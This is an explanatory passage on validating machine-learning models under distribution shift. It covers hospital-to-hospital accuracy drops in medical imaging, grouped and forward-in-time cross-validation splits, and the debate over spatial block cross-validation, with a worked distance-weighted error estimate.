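Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study in which networks that detected pneumonia on X-rays from one hospital did worse on X-rays from another, because the two hospitals produced their images slightly differently. Vangala and colleagues measured a similar drop for brain tumours. They trained six networks on a collection of 253 scans. Balanced accuracy averaged 74.5% on held-out scans from that collection and 56.5% on scans from another public collection, where guessing would give 50%.

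The failure was even larger when they applied their classifier based on file properties to chest X-rays. Its balanced accuracy was 99.2% in cross-validation within the official training set, but 49.6% on the official test set. Some link between file properties and diagnosis was present throughout the training files, and therefore in every left-out fold, but was absent from the test files.

Developers can often imitate the expected change by choosing what to leave out:

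| Future examples | Split |
|---|---|
| New patients at the same hospitals | Keep each patient in one fold |
| Patients at new hospitals | Leave out one hospital at a time |
| Next year's data | Train on earlier data, test on later data |
| Places far from any training site | Leave out whole blocks of the map |
| Kinds of object absent from training | Leave out whole classes |

For a forward-in-time split, a developer might train on January to June and test on July, then train on January to July and test on August, and so on. The early models have less data than the final one, so the average test score tends to underestimate the final model's performance if the data distribution stays the same over time. Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025), in *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, left out whole classes to test methods for flagging images that belong to no known class. They split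 the known classes in the ordinary way and kept each unknown class in a single fold, so that the unknown classes used for testing were always new to the method.

Splits that hold out whole groups, such as hospitals, can only test a model on changes that the data already contain. If the scans come from five hospitals, leaving out one hospital at a time gives five results, which are too few to describe hospitals in general. The next hospital may also have a scanner that none of the five uses.

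### Can a split be too strict?

Researchers who map forests, soils or species disagree about whether to use blocked splits, which hold out whole areas instead of scattered sites. Nearby sites resemble each other, so a randomly chosen test site usually has a close neighbour in the training set. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend block cross-validation for data with this kind of dependence. Critics reply that predictions for the map also benefit from nearby training sites, so blocking tests the model on a harder task than mapping.

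Either side can be right, depending on where the training sites are. Suppose a network's error is 5% at places 5 kilometres from the nearest training site and 20% at places 50 kilometres away. If the sites cover the region evenly, so that every place is about 5 kilometres from one, the map's true error is 5%. A random split of many sites estimates this well, while leaving out large blocks could give an estimate close to 20%. If the sites instead lie close together along a few roads and most of the region is 50 kilometres away, the map's true error is near 20%, but the random split still gives 5%.

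Most maps fall between these cases. A developer can measure the held-out error at several distances and weight each result by the share of the map at that distance. If the error is 5% near a site and 20% far from one, and 90% of the region is near a site and 10% is far, the estimate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 6.5%. The same calculation works for a clinic where some future scans will come from patients already in the training set and the rest from new ones.
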